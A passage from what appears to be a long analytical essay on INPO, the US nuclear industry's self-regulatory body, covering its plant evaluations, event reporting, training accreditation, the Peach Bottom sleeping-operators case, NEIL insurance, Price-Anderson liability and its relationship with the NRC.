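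INPO also examines areas that the NRC usually doesn't, including the head office. Every six years a team evaluates how a company's executives support and supervise their plants, from hiring to buying parts. Ho Nieh, the chair of the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Scott Morris, a former NRC official, described it similarly. Nieh's praise deserves a little less weight because he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify cutting his own agency's inspections. But both men know the NRC's inspections first-hand, and INPO's published procedures support their description as far as the range of subjects is concerned.

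A regulator has good reasons to ask narrower questions. Because it can punish a company, it must be able to show that the company broke a rule, and the company can contest the finding. An inspector can't cite a plant just because its shift supervisor seems too ready to take over from the operators. An INPO evaluator can raise this with the chief executive, and evaluators who supervise control rooms at other plants will probably notice it because they have seen many crews handle the same emergency. The same is true of a repair that has been postponed five times. Managers may have properly approved each delay, but anyone who has run a maintenance department would want to know why the repair still hasn't been done.

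However, people with the same background can share mistaken beliefs. An evaluator from another plant who had watched the crew at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling might well have approved, because the crew was following its training. Peer evaluators are good at spotting departures from the industry's best practice but less likely to notice when the best practice is wrong, so INPO needs evidence from real events to find those errors.

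INPO's standard covers reliability as well as safety. Place put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. Executives therefore have a commercial reason to welcome much of INPO's advice, which presumably makes its criticism easier to accept.

### How a lesson spreads

The manufacturer never sent out the memorandum about the 1977 warning from Davis-Besse. INPO's event-sharing programme requires plants to report their mistakes and equipment failures to a database that all members can search. The most urgent reports are due within six business days and routine ones within ninety days. In 2007 US plants were sending more than 2,000 reports a year, or thirty to forty from each station.

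INPO's staff screen each report, label it and judge how significant it is. An AI system now adds some of the labels, based on keywords, to help INPO track trends. If other plants could have the same problem, INPO issues an event report at one of four levels. Level 1 and 2 reports contain recommendations that every member must act on. Level 3 and 4 reports describe an event or a trend, and each plant decides how to respond.

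The most famous case is the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002. Plants with the same design could respond at once by inspecting their own lids. INPO's analysts also asked why people at Davis-Besse had tolerated the signs of a leak for so long. Their report, published the same year under an older naming system, focused on the plant's safety culture, meaning how far its managers and staff put safety ahead of other aims.

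Its three main recommendations were that each plant discuss the case with all its nuclear managers and supervisors, regularly assess its own attitude to safety, and investigate any readings or conditions it could not readily explain. According to INPO, every US plant carried these out, and INPO's evaluation teams reviewed what each had done. WANO republished the report for plants abroad. In 2003 INPO also began separate visits to reactors of this general type to check how staff looked for acid leaks and corrosion.

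It is much easier for an evaluator to confirm that a discussion took place than that it changed anyone's mind. Recommendations about equipment are easier to check. One team following up an earlier report on transformers found a fault that would probably have destroyed the plant's transformer if left alone. In another case, a plant found damage to a cylinder in one of its emergency diesel generators, and other plants read the report and inspected theirs before anything failed. INPO chose these examples itself, but they show how the programme can prevent a failure.

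Plants take INPO's follow-up seriously enough to rehearse for it. In 2017 INPO issued a Level 1 report, 17-5, after noticing a worsening trend in operator mistakes. The Utilities Service Alliance, a group of nuclear stations, sent small teams to check each member's response before INPO arrived. A manager from the South Texas plant led the teams, which included an operations specialist and a training specialist from other stations. They identified recommendations that needed more work and gave the plant a written report. Their stated aim was for INPO to grade nothing as unsatisfactory. Even with this preparation, the plants had to do the recommended work to pass.

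INPO also has to keep teaching some lessons indefinitely, because staff retire and attention moves elsewhere. In 2004 and early 2005, a little over half of its criticisms of operations concerned operators' weakness in the fundamentals of their job. INPO agreed on definitions with the industry, sent teams to help and revised the training. In the autumn of 2016 it noticed another rise in events of the same kind and began a new round of visits. Failures of the plants' main generators doubled between 1999 and 2003. INPO started special visits in 2004 and stopped them when performance improved, but it resumed monitoring in 2016 because problems were increasing again.

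### Accrediting the training

After the accident at Three Mile Island, INPO also took on accrediting plants' training programmes. Accreditation covers twelve kinds of training, including those for reactor operators, shift managers, electricians and chemistry technicians. A separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board makes the decisions. It held its first formal meeting in August 1983, according to the NRC, and accredited five programmes at the Oconee plant in South Carolina.

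Accreditation begins with a self-study, in which the plant compares its training with objectives that INPO and the industry wrote together. The plant must show that it analyses what a job requires, designs and develops training to match, delivers it, and evaluates whether people can do the job. A team of INPO staff and people from other plants then visits to check. Since 2002 the objectives have put more weight on whether training improves the plant's performance.

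The plant's case then goes to the accrediting board, where five members hear it. They come from a pool of sixteen to twenty-four people drawn from the industry, universities, training outside the nuclear field, and NRC nominees. At least three of the five must come from outside the utilities. INPO organises and supports the board but doesn't vote, and its own plant evaluations have no such outside majority. This difference matters because the NRC accepts accreditation as a way of meeting its own training requirements.

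The board can renew or withdraw a programme's accreditation, or put the programme on probation. It can also defer accrediting a new programme until the plant has fixed the problems. A plant on probation has a fixed time to improve its training and defend it before the board again. In 2006 the board considered 160 programmes at twenty-seven stations and renewed accreditation for 148. It put the other twelve, at two stations, on probation for six months. Both stations spent considerable effort and money on improvements, and the board then renewed their accreditation.

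So the board does sometimes refuse renewal, although both stations eventually got it. In Entergy's *Credibility, Competency, Teamwork at the Core of Nuclear Training Programs’ Accreditation*, the company's training manager took pride in the board's unanimous votes to renew in 2019. The unanimity may reflect excellent training, or it may mean that INPO's help usually resolves problems before the hearing. Either would be a reasonable result. In 2007 plants had to renew every four years, and they now do so every six.

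### An illustration: one plant through a full cycle

No complete evaluation is public, so the plant in this example is invented, though it follows INPO's published procedures.

A twenty-person team arrives at a two-reactor station for its large review. In the simulator, the crew loses the water supply to the steam generators. An evaluator who supervises a control room in another state sees the shift supervisor lean over the panel to help with a valve, and for three minutes nobody watches the plant as a whole. The crew recovers. A maintenance evaluator finds a pump repair that managers have postponed five times, each time with the required signatures. Several technicians tell a third evaluator that they have stopped reporting small faults because nothing happens when they do.

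When the evaluators compare notes, they see supervisors absorbed in individual tasks and managers who have got used to small problems, although nobody has broken a rule. The team writes up two areas for improvement. At the exit meeting, the chief executive learns that the plant has been rated 3. The team leader adds, as a personal impression, that the plant seems to depend heavily on one capable deputy who is about to retire.

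The company replies in writing that it will retrain its supervisors, reserve time each week for postponed repairs, and choose a successor for the deputy. INPO places the station under augmented monitoring, and an operations manager from a stronger plant spends a week coaching the crews. Over the next year, the list of postponed repairs gets shorter.

Meanwhile, a pump bearing fails at a plant in another state. INPO finds that many stations use the same bearing and issues a Level 2 report recommending that they inspect it. The station must now inspect its bearings, even though its pumps are running normally.

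Two years after the large review, INPO returns. Because of the earlier findings, it adds an operations peer and a maintenance peer to its basic team of four. In the simulator, the supervisor now stands back and directs the crew. The maintenance peer asks about the bearing inspections and finds that the station has done them on only one of its two reactors. The team records this as an area of concern but raises the station's rating to 2.

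A year later, the accreditation of the station's operator training comes up for renewal. The visiting team asks whether new supervisors also learn to stand back, or only the crews that INPO watched. The station has changed its course for experienced supervisors but forgot to change the one for new supervisors. The accrediting board puts that programme on probation for six months, and the station rewrites the course and returns to the board. The next large team arrives four years after the first, and by then the deputy has retired.

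## How INPO makes its members comply

INPO has no legal power over its members, so it puts pressure on them by telling more and more people what its inspectors have found. It first tells the company's chief executive in private. If the plant doesn't improve, INPO can tell the chief executives of the other member companies, the company's own board and the NRC. It can also suspend the company's membership, which would threaten the company's insurance.

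INPO acquired these means slowly. In the early 1980s it had little more than the private meeting at the end of an evaluation, and a chief executive who disliked the findings could ignore the report. INPO only went over a chief executive's head in earnest late in the decade, after one plant had become a serious embarrassment.

### Pressure from other executives

At first INPO told each chief executive only his own plants' ratings. Later it showed all the chief executives everyone's ratings in a closed session of their annual meeting. Rees describes INPO's president presenting the ratings company by company. Executives with the best plants could enjoy the moment, while those with the worst sat among peers whose businesses they were putting at risk. INPO still holds the meeting. According to Gallier, David Wright, then chair of the NRC, appeared there in November 2025.

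An executive finds it harder to dismiss criticism from INPO's staff as fussiness when the heads of similar companies have just seen his rating. The pressure seems to reach the plants too. An anonymous reader of a newsletter by Devanney, a fierce critic of US nuclear regulation, recalled that people at his plant would "bend over backwards to please INPO" but would fight the NRC when they thought they were right. This is only one person's recollection, but it fits how the Utilities Service Alliance prepared its members for INPO's visits.

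Executives can also use their influence over each other to keep damaging information from the public. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued Babcock and Wilcox, and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recounts that the two sides abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted no more bad publicity. Those owners were protecting the industry's reputation, which is also why they wanted safer plants.

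A letter to the utility's board is a more serious step, because directors can dismiss a chief executive. It is also awkward for INPO, whose own board consists of utility executives.

### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom is a nuclear station on the Susquehanna, downstream from Three Mile Island. In the 1980s Philadelphia Electric ran its two working reactors and owned them jointly with other utilities. The best account of INPO's dealings with the company is a long letter that Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to a committee of its directors in January 1988. The letter is now in the NRC's public files. Pate was not neutral, because he was making a case against the company's managers. But he attached INPO's earlier reports, and the company replied that the letter raised no new substantive issues and that its managers accepted full responsibility.

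In December 1984 INPO's fourth evaluation of the plant found that its performance was declining. INPO told James Everett, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer that supervisors were unwilling to confront or correct their staff, and that the plant's managers expected someone higher up to overrule them if they tried to enforce high standards.

INPO came back earlier than usual, in December 1985. The *Peach Bottom Chronology*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that this evaluation listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. INPO gave the plant a 5, its lowest rating, and Pate wrote to Everett that standards there were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO followed it with a special letter. In April 1986 a small team checked on progress, and Pate met the two executives privately to discuss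 a recent control rod error. Peach Bottom had not trained its operators on similar earlier errors at other plants.

The NRC had no more success. In June 1986 it imposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of operator mistakes, and its most senior staff official wrote to Everett about the operators' complacency. In November the NRC's chairman also met Everett in private. By then INPO had evaluated the plant again, found some improvement, and raised the plant's rating to 4.

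Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers tried to get the company's managers to deal with the operators' behaviour, and when that failed they went to the NRC.

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) dates the report of sleeping operators to 24 March 1987. A week later the NRC gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor then running. The other was already shut for refuelling. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*, operators had been sleeping on the night shift for at least five months, so they had probably started by the time INPO gave the plant its better rating. INPO's evaluators had correctly described a poorly supervised workforce but had not caught anyone asleep in the control room, perhaps because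 operators stayed awake while the evaluators were there.

At Everett's request, INPO formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly reviewing it with the panel. That month a committee of directors asked Pate for a briefing. He told them that the plan might well persuade the NRC to let the plant restart, but that the company's approach to running its reactors had not changed and the improvements were unlikely to last. The chief operating officer went to Atlanta to dispute this, saying the company's consultants had found that the problems were confined to Peach Bottom. The next day the consultants' president told Pate that the problems originated at head office, and that he had told both executives so weeks earlier.

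The company nevertheless told the NRC's commissioners much the same story on 14 September. The chairman gave the company the strongest tongue-lashing that an NRC spokesman had ever heard from him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). The chief operating officer told a member of the industry panel that this was about what he had expected and just one of the necessary hurdles. INPO evaluated the plant again that month and returned its rating to 5. In October a team presented its criticisms of head office, and Everett asked, in effect, whether INPO didn't realise that the company had just reorganised.

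INPO was also having trouble finding out what had happened at the plant. The company had interviewed many of the staff but at first refused to show INPO the results. Pate insisted, and on 10 December an INPO manager went through about seven inches of documents. At least one interviewee described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. There were also accounts of video games and rubber band fights. Nobody at the company had written an analysis, or even a summary. INPO therefore did not learn how bad things had been until more than eight months after the NRC closed the plant.

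In the letter he sent on 11 January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but he put the overall responsibility on head office. He wrote that the company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant's manager from their jobs but had apparently held nobody at head office accountable. He said that moving the same managers into different jobs would not be enough, and he strongly implied to the directors that the two top executives should go.

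Pate also provided copies of the letter for every director and asked Everett to send it to the plant's other owners, its insurer and the NRC. The company forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January, along with a list of changes. The company had hired twenty-nine people from outside, put a veteran of the navy's nuclear programme in charge of the site, and begun looking for an outsider to run its nuclear business.

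Both top executives lost their jobs. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) cites Rees for the view that INPO orchestrated their removal by taking its unheeded warnings to the board and the NRC. Trout's later article says INPO leaked the information to the NRC, but the letter doesn't support this. INPO asked the company to hand over the criticism, and the company did so.

The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, mostly for plant changes and replacement electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC had also imposed a $1.25 million fine, the largest in its history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The fine was half of one percent of what the shutdown cost.

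INPO had failed on its own. It identified the underlying problem twenty-seven months before the shutdown, but it took its warnings to two men who were a large part of that problem. It had good reason to approach the directors in January 1986, after the rating of 5 and the defensive exit meeting, but Pate briefed them only when they asked, five months after the NRC had closed the plant. It is hard to know whether Everett would have lost his job over the same letter while the reactors were running and earning money, but the board would surely have found it easier to ignore.

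The NRC's warnings and first penalty had not worked either, and it closed the plant only after other people told it about the sleeping. The shutdown order gave the company a strong reason to change, but its first plan was to replace the operators, which the commissioners rejected in September. INPO could then show the directors three years of evidence that the trouble came from top management, which made it much harder for them to keep the same people in charge.

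### Insurance from NEIL

One recipient of Pate's letter was Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that nuclear operators own jointly. It covers damage to their plants and the cost of long outages. The industry had been planning this insurance in 1979.

As Selby had expected, a company must belong to INPO to buy a policy from NEIL, and Trout reports that INPO's inspections affect both NEIL's decisions about cover and its premiums. As a condition of insurance, NEIL also asked Philadelphia Electric to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation of the company's reactors, and the company agreed in November 1984. INPO's findings were already becoming less private, because an insurer owned by the other utilities could now read them.

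The effect on insurance premiums is probably the weaker part of this arrangement. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2006) for the South Texas plant cost $1,963,000 for a year. If a better INPO rating had cut that by a tenth, the plant would have saved about $196,000. Place puts the cost of a single emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. Plants also buy other cover from NEIL, so the full saving could be larger, but it would still be small compared with the cost of running a plant badly.

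Losing the cover altogether would be far more serious. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor site, because it worried that owners could not pay for the work themselves. The minimum is now $1.06 billion for each site, and the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, published in July 2025, states that only NEIL provides it. If INPO suspended a company and NEIL then withdrew its cover, the company would breach the NRC's rules and could not keep running its reactors for long, even though INPO itself has no power to close a plant. That penalty is so drastic that INPO could credibly threaten it only against a very bad plant, not over a postponed repair or a weak training course.

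NEIL also gives its members a direct financial interest in one another's plants. If its funds run short, it can demand up to ten times each member's annual premium, although Captive International (2019) noted that NEIL had never done so. For the South Texas policy, the maximum would have been nearly $20 million.

### What an accident elsewhere costs

NEIL covers the operators' own losses. Claims from the public come under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because companies would not build reactors if one accident could bring unlimited claims. The original law capped the total at $560 million. Private insurers would pay the first $60 million, the most they would then cover, and the federal government would pay up to $500 million more.

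*The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report prepared for the NRC (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), explains that Congress began to shift the government's share onto the industry in 1975. If claims from an accident exceeded the private insurance, the owner of every large reactor would have to help pay the rest, up to $5 million per reactor. This payment is called a retrospective premium because it falls due only after an accident. Congress raised the maximum to $63 million in 1988 and to $95.8 million in 2005, with later increases for inflation.

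To find what each owner owes per reactor, subtract the private insurance from the total claims and divide by the number of reactors in the scheme:

*payment per reactor = (claims − private insurance) ÷ number of reactors, up to the legal maximum*

The table uses the sixty-five reactors running in early 1979, which slightly overstates the number if any were too small to take part.

| | 1979 | 2025 |
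|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $140 million | $500 million |
| Reactors sharing the rest | about 65 | 95 |
| Maximum payment per reactor | $5 million | about $158 million |
| Total the owners could have to pay | about $325 million | about $15 billion |
| Payment per reactor if claims reach $300 million | about $2.5 million | nothing |
| Payment per reactor if claims reach $10 billion | $5 million | $100 million |

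Today's owners could also owe a surcharge of up to 5 percent, or $7.9 million, which brings the maximum to about $166 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The law caps annual payments, so the company would pay that amount over several years.

### Whether shared liability created INPO

Some writers say this law led to INPO's creation. Devanney says the accident made owners realise they were insuring each other under a "suicide pact", and that they founded INPO in response. Reddy, writing about liability for AI, says only that INPO emerged partly because operators could have to pay for one another's negligence.

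The timing is evidence against the strong version of Devanney's argument. Owners had shared liability since the 1975 law, but Trout notes that they did not create a body like INPO until after the accident. Devanney could reply that people often ignore a risk until something goes wrong, but Three Mile Island cost the other owners nothing under the scheme and would have reassured them about their Price-Anderson liability. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, the last of them resolved in 2003, which was roughly half of the private insurance available in 1979.

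The amounts were also too small. The NRC commissioners' pessimistic 1985 estimate implied about one severe accident per 3,000 reactor-years, or about a 2.2 percent chance of one each year among sixty-five reactors. Even if every such accident had led to the maximum payment of $5 million, the average cost would have been about $108,000 a year for each reactor, well below the roughly $170,000 that INPO cost at the start. An owner who cared only about this liability would have lost money on INPO even if it had prevented every accident.

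Owners had much more to lose at their own plants. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, argues that operators formed INPO after recognising how large their own uninsured losses could be. This fits the sums involved and the industry's decision to plan INPO and better plant insurance together. The shutdown at Peach Bottom, which did not follow an accident, cost Philadelphia Electric about $125 million per reactor, twenty-five times the most it could have owed under the 1979 rules for an accident elsewhere. Executives also feared damage to the whole industry, which could have cost them far more than any retrospective premium.

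Reddy's milder claim is harder to rule out, since the retrospective premium may well have been among some executives' concerns. The premium is also more plausible as a reason for companies to keep supporting INPO now. If ninety-five reactors had accidents at the rate of the NRC's core-damage benchmark, and each accident led to the maximum payment of $158 million per reactor, the average cost would be about $1.5 million a year per reactor, somewhat more than the roughly $1.2 million that INPO now spends on each. But this assumes about $15 billion in claims from each accident, and an accident with claims like those from Three Mile Island would cost the other owners nothing under the Act.

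## How INPO and the NRC depend on each other

INPO needs the NRC when a problem requires legal enforcement. The NRC gets information from INPO that its own inspectors would struggle to collect, and it leaves many problems for INPO to fix. They put much of this arrangement in writing, and in the 1980s and early 1990s a consumer group made them defend it in court.

### The memoranda of agreement

By June 1981 the NRC, INPO and the industry's Nuclear Safety Analysis Center had signed an agreement to share data from operating plants, as Dircks reported in *Memorandum of Agreement with INPO and NSAC on a Cooperative Relationship* (1981). The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO covered much more, with appendices on operating events, inspections, training, accident investigations and construction. The two replaced it with a version dated September 2013. They were still using that version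 in 2019, according to Cowdrey's summary (2019) of their annual meeting on training.

The 2007 agreement was not a contract, and neither side could enforce it. The NRC could depart from it whenever its duties required, and promised only to warn INPO first where practical. How much the NRC could see depended on the kind of information:

| INPO's information | The NRC's access under the 2007 agreement |
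|---|---|
| Plant evaluation reports | Staff could read them at the plant or at INPO's offices in Atlanta |
| Accreditation reports | The same |
| Reports on significant events | INPO sent copies, which the NRC kept from the public |
| Data on equipment failures | Direct use of INPO's database |
| Plants' performance figures | Mostly on request. The NRC could publish industry-wide results and each plant's radiation exposure |
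| Criteria for accrediting training | INPO sent copies and made them public |

Several times a year, NRC staff could also observe an INPO plant evaluation if the plant's owner agreed. Observers from the NRC's regional offices would not normally visit plants in their own region, which presumably reassured owners that the observer wasn't preparing the next inspection. INPO, in turn, recommended industry experts for the NRC teams that investigated serious incidents.

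The NRC left INPO to pursue most of its own findings. The NRC would step in only over significant safety problems for which it had "no other reasonable alternative". It also intended to cut back inspections that duplicated INPO's evaluations, as long as INPO's programme kept working and the NRC could review it properly.

Suppose an INPO team found that supervisors at a plant rarely corrected their staff, and that technicians had skipped a test the plant's licence required. The company would have to answer to INPO for both problems. The NRC's inspector could read about both findings at the plant, but would normally leave the supervision problem to INPO. The NRC could take action over the skipped test because it broke a rule, and would apply the same policy as for violations that companies find themselves.

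INPO's duty to inform the NRC was vaguer. In regular phone calls, it told the NRC which recent events it considered significant. But it shared information about particular plants case by case, and either side could hold back fragmentary or privileged information. Once the holder had verified such information and found it important to a significant safety conclusion, it was supposed to take "appropriate and timely steps" to lift the restriction. The agreement tied this duty to no particular rating or deadline and required only best efforts. These terms would probably have let INPO keep pressing Peach Bottom's executives in private, as it did in 1986.

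Under the agreement, the NRC generally could not give INPO information it was withholding from the public, and INPO could not use their meetings to advise the NRC on policy. The NRC put minutes of the meetings on public file, which made the meetings less useful for quiet lobbying. If INPO had already warned plants about a hazard, the NRC could take that into account, but it could not be the NRC's only reason for not issuing its own warning.

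### Training: from a policy statement to a rule

The NRC relied on INPO most heavily for training. In a law that took effect in January 1983, Congress gave the NRC twelve months to issue regulations "or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" on training. Either way, the NRC had to "establish ... instructional requirements" for the plants.

According to *Training and Qualification*, the NRC's own history of the subject, the agency's staff proposed a rule in February 1984 under which companies would work out what each job required and the NRC would judge whether their training was suitable and effective. INPO had already begun accrediting training programmes, and Wilkinson, its retiring president, warned that a rule would "bring most of the industry accreditation effort to a halt". Other industry representatives argued that companies would settle for meeting the NRC's requirements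 instead of aiming higher.

In June 1984, Commissioner Victor Gilinsky criticised the industry for lobbying for weak requirements on shift experience, writing that it seemed "not yet capable of policing its members".

In March 1985 the commissioners gave the industry most of what it wanted. They issued a policy statement endorsing INPO's accreditation and agreed to hold off on new rules for two years if the industry kept its promises. By about early 1986, INPO had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites. Although INPO kept most of its criticism private, Pate told the NRC that it would publicly name utilities that missed its deadlines, and that they would "suffer considerable public embarrassment".

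NRC staff observed INPO's accreditation visits and the accrediting board's meetings, and audited training at eight utilities. They concluded that the industry was making progress, and in 1988 the commissioners reissued the policy statement with minor changes.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued to get binding rules and won in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (*Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1990). Chief Judge Patricia Wald accepted that "guidance" could mean mere advice but held that "requirements" had to be mandatory.

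The NRC argued that its policy statement amounted to a requirement because the agency would act against companies with poor training. But its lawyer conceded that ignoring the statement was not in itself a violation. To punish a company, the NRC would have to show that the plant was unsafe under the law and the agency's other regulations. Wald acknowledged that most or even all companies might be complying voluntarily, but said that to call this a requirement was "to mock the word".

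The NRC and the industry also claimed that binding rules would make plants less safe by stifling self-regulation. Wald did not decide whether they were right. She wrote that Congress had chosen how to improve training, so the NRC and the industry would have to make that argument to Congress.

Four other judges on the court disagreed with the ruling but saw no need to rehear the case. They thought the NRC could probably write "regulations" that kept most of the flexibility it wanted, and they were right. When the NRC's staff drafted a rule in 1991, the commissioners unanimously rejected it as too prescriptive and asked for one that covered the same jobs as INPO's accreditation.

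Bahadur's *Implementation of Commission Action* (1993), the memorandum that sent the final rule for publication, includes the NRC's replies to the public comments. Thirty people and organizations commented, virtually all of them directly involved in the industry. Many wanted the rule to cover only the programmes INPO already accredited. The NRC kept to that scope, judged the existing programmes satisfactory, and adopted INPO's name for one category of staff.

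The 1993 rule let the NRC penalise a company for lacking a proper training programme without first proving that its plant was unsafe. In practice it probably changed little, because the NRC accepted accreditation as one way to comply and expected accredited programmes to stay as they were. Accreditation continued, although Wilkinson had predicted that it would come to a halt. This hardly tests his prediction, because the NRC had designed the rule around INPO's programme.

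The NRC continued to examine reactor operators itself, but it inspected training programmes only when it saw signs of a problem. If the accrediting board put a programme on probation, an NRC inspector would read INPO's report at the plant and check for safety problems. The inspector would describe any serious problems in a monthly report but leave out the programme's accreditation status, so people living near the plant could not learn of the probation from these reports.

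### The maintenance rule

The industry also asked to handle maintenance itself, but this time the NRC refused. In July 1991, without a court order, it adopted a rule that required companies to set goals for equipment important to safety and monitor whether the equipment met them.

The rule left companies considerable freedom because they set the goals themselves. Still, it is good evidence that the industry could not avoid regulation just by promising to regulate itself. The commissioners rejected the staff's draft training rule a few months later, so they may have trusted the industry's training more than its maintenance.

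### Whether the public may read INPO's reports

In 1984 Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for INPO's reports on significant events at nuclear plants, though not for its evaluations of individual plants. INPO compiled the event reports partly from candid comments by plant employees and sent them to its members and the NRC. Critical Mass made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, but the NRC refused because the Act exempts confidential commercial information.

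The case lasted eight years. Under a 1974 precedent, information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The NRC had difficulty meeting this test because it could compel companies to hand over the reports. A district judge accepted that compelled reports might be less candid, but the appeals court wanted more evidence. The district court ruled for the NRC again, partly because disclosure would create "antagonism", and the appeals court sent the case back a second time, as the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991) describes.

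This time the appeals judges wanted evidence from ordinary employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO. That evidence would have been useful, but the NRC never had to provide it because the full court set the decision aside and reheard the case.

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC by seven to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). The court kept the old test for information that the government requires people to provide, but held that commercial information given voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. INPO did not customarily release its reports, so the NRC could withhold them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, according to the Department of Justice.

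Judge James Buckley, who wrote the majority opinion, considered it common sense that people will stop volunteering information if the government reveals it. The NRC can order a company to hand over a report, but it can't make a technician speak frankly to whoever writes it. A technician who skipped a check may well be less willing to admit it if a newspaper could print the admission.

Critical Mass replied that agencies and companies could "conspire" to hide information by having companies volunteer what the agencies could have demanded. It alleged that the NRC had planned to require far more reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system and share the results. Buckley did not decide whether this was true, but answered that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that would make the most information public.

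Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the appeals court, wrote the dissent. She argued that the reports and the NRC's response to them would help the public judge how well the NRC was doing its job, which was the purpose of the Act. She also objected that a company could now make information confidential simply by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and that no judge would ask whether the custom was reasonable. As one example, she cited a lower court's ruling that the Food and Drug Administration could not withhold voluntarily submitted animal tests and complaint surveys on silicone breast implants. A company would not customarily publish such information because it reflected badly on the product.

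The candour argument seems stronger for plant evaluations than for the event reports at issue in the case. An evaluation may depend on what a few identifiable people say about their managers, but a report on a failed valve can usually explain the failure without identifying anyone. INPO was also sending the event reports to every other operator already. Publishing them might have embarrassed the industry and made some employees more cautious, but the court never found out how much more cautious they would have been.

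Secrecy also made it hard for people near a plant to know what to ask for. In a letter in the NRC's files, the citizens' group Retire Nine Mile One asked how many reports INPO had written about the nuclear operations of Niagara Mohawk, the plant's owner. The group complained that an industry organization had become the industry's watchdog and shut out the public scrutiny that the law guaranteed.

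### Whether the NRC strengthens INPO or relies on it too much

One view is that INPO gets much of its force from the threat of regulation, and the training dispute supports this. INPO was already planning to accredit training in 1979, but its accrediting board did not hold its first formal meeting until seven months after Congress told the NRC to act. In January 1985 Senator Patrick Moynihan introduced a bill to create a national academy to train plant staff, and that September INPO opened its own National Academy for Nuclear Training. INPO might have done all this eventually without the prospect of a federal rule or academy, but probably more slowly.

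Peach Bottom supports the same view, since INPO's warnings had little effect on the company's leadership until the NRC had closed the plant.

Critics think relying on INPO and its members lets the NRC do less. They often call this regulatory capture, meaning an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. James Riccio, a lawyer at the Critical Mass Energy Project, wrote in his foreword to POGO's 1996 report that "the nuclear industry cannot be trusted to regulate itself" and that the NRC lacked either the resources or the commitment to do the job. POGO also cited a 1993 report by the NRC's inspector general in which inspectors said their superiors had discouraged them from finding violations. Some said they had lost rewards or promotions as a result.

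Those allegations are serious, but they concern the NRC's dealings with the companies more than INPO. Ivan Selin, a former NRC chairman whom POGO quotes, gives a clearer example of dependence. When the NRC raised a problem with motor-operated valves, the industry denied it without investigating, and the agency spent a lot of time and money proving that the problem existed. Selin said the NRC often couldn't judge the extent of such problems accurately without the industry's cooperation. A regulator in that position has some reason to avoid antagonising companies, although the NRC persisted in this case.

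The best evidence that INPO in particular lets the NRC do less comes from the NRC itself. Its 2007 agreement with INPO envisaged fewer overlapping inspections, and the NRC inspected training programmes only when something seemed wrong. Scott Morris, the former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak" to INPO in training. He was describing what he saw as a sensible division of labour, and called the two bodies complementary.

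He has a point, because an agency with limited staff should not repeat work that someone else does well. The NRC also kept some oversight by examining operators, observing at least one accreditation visit a year and nominating members of the accrediting board. The charge of capture is more persuasive when applied to the NRC's response to the 1990 ruling. A court ordered it to set binding requirements, and it wrote a rule that it expected to change nothing in the accredited programmes. This was reasonable if those programmes were as good as the NRC believed, but outsiders had little access to the evidence.

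Both views can be correct. The threat of regulation may push INPO to do better, and INPO's success then gives the NRC a reason to inspect less, as the NRC's current chairman has argued. But inspecting less can gradually weaken the threat. INPO had to take the threat seriously in 1984 because the NRC's staff had already drafted a training rule. If the NRC leaves a subject to INPO for decades, it may no longer have people who know enough about it to write a good rule.

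## Evidence on whether US plants became safer

By every routine measure, US reactors run much better than they did before Three Mile Island. They shut down unexpectedly far less often, expose their workers to less radiation and produce more electricity. It is harder to establish whether a meltdown has become less likely, because meltdowns are too rare to show a trend. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO, since so much else changed at the same time.

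### What years without a meltdown prove

Since the accident, US reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years (about forty-seven years with an average of some ninety-five reactors) without another meltdown. If the true rate is *r* meltdowns per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in *N* reactor-years is

*(1 − r)^N, or approximately e^(−rN)*

| Assumed rate of meltdowns | Expected number in 4,500 reactor-years | Chance of seeing none |
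|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,500 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.45 | 64% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.045 | 96% |

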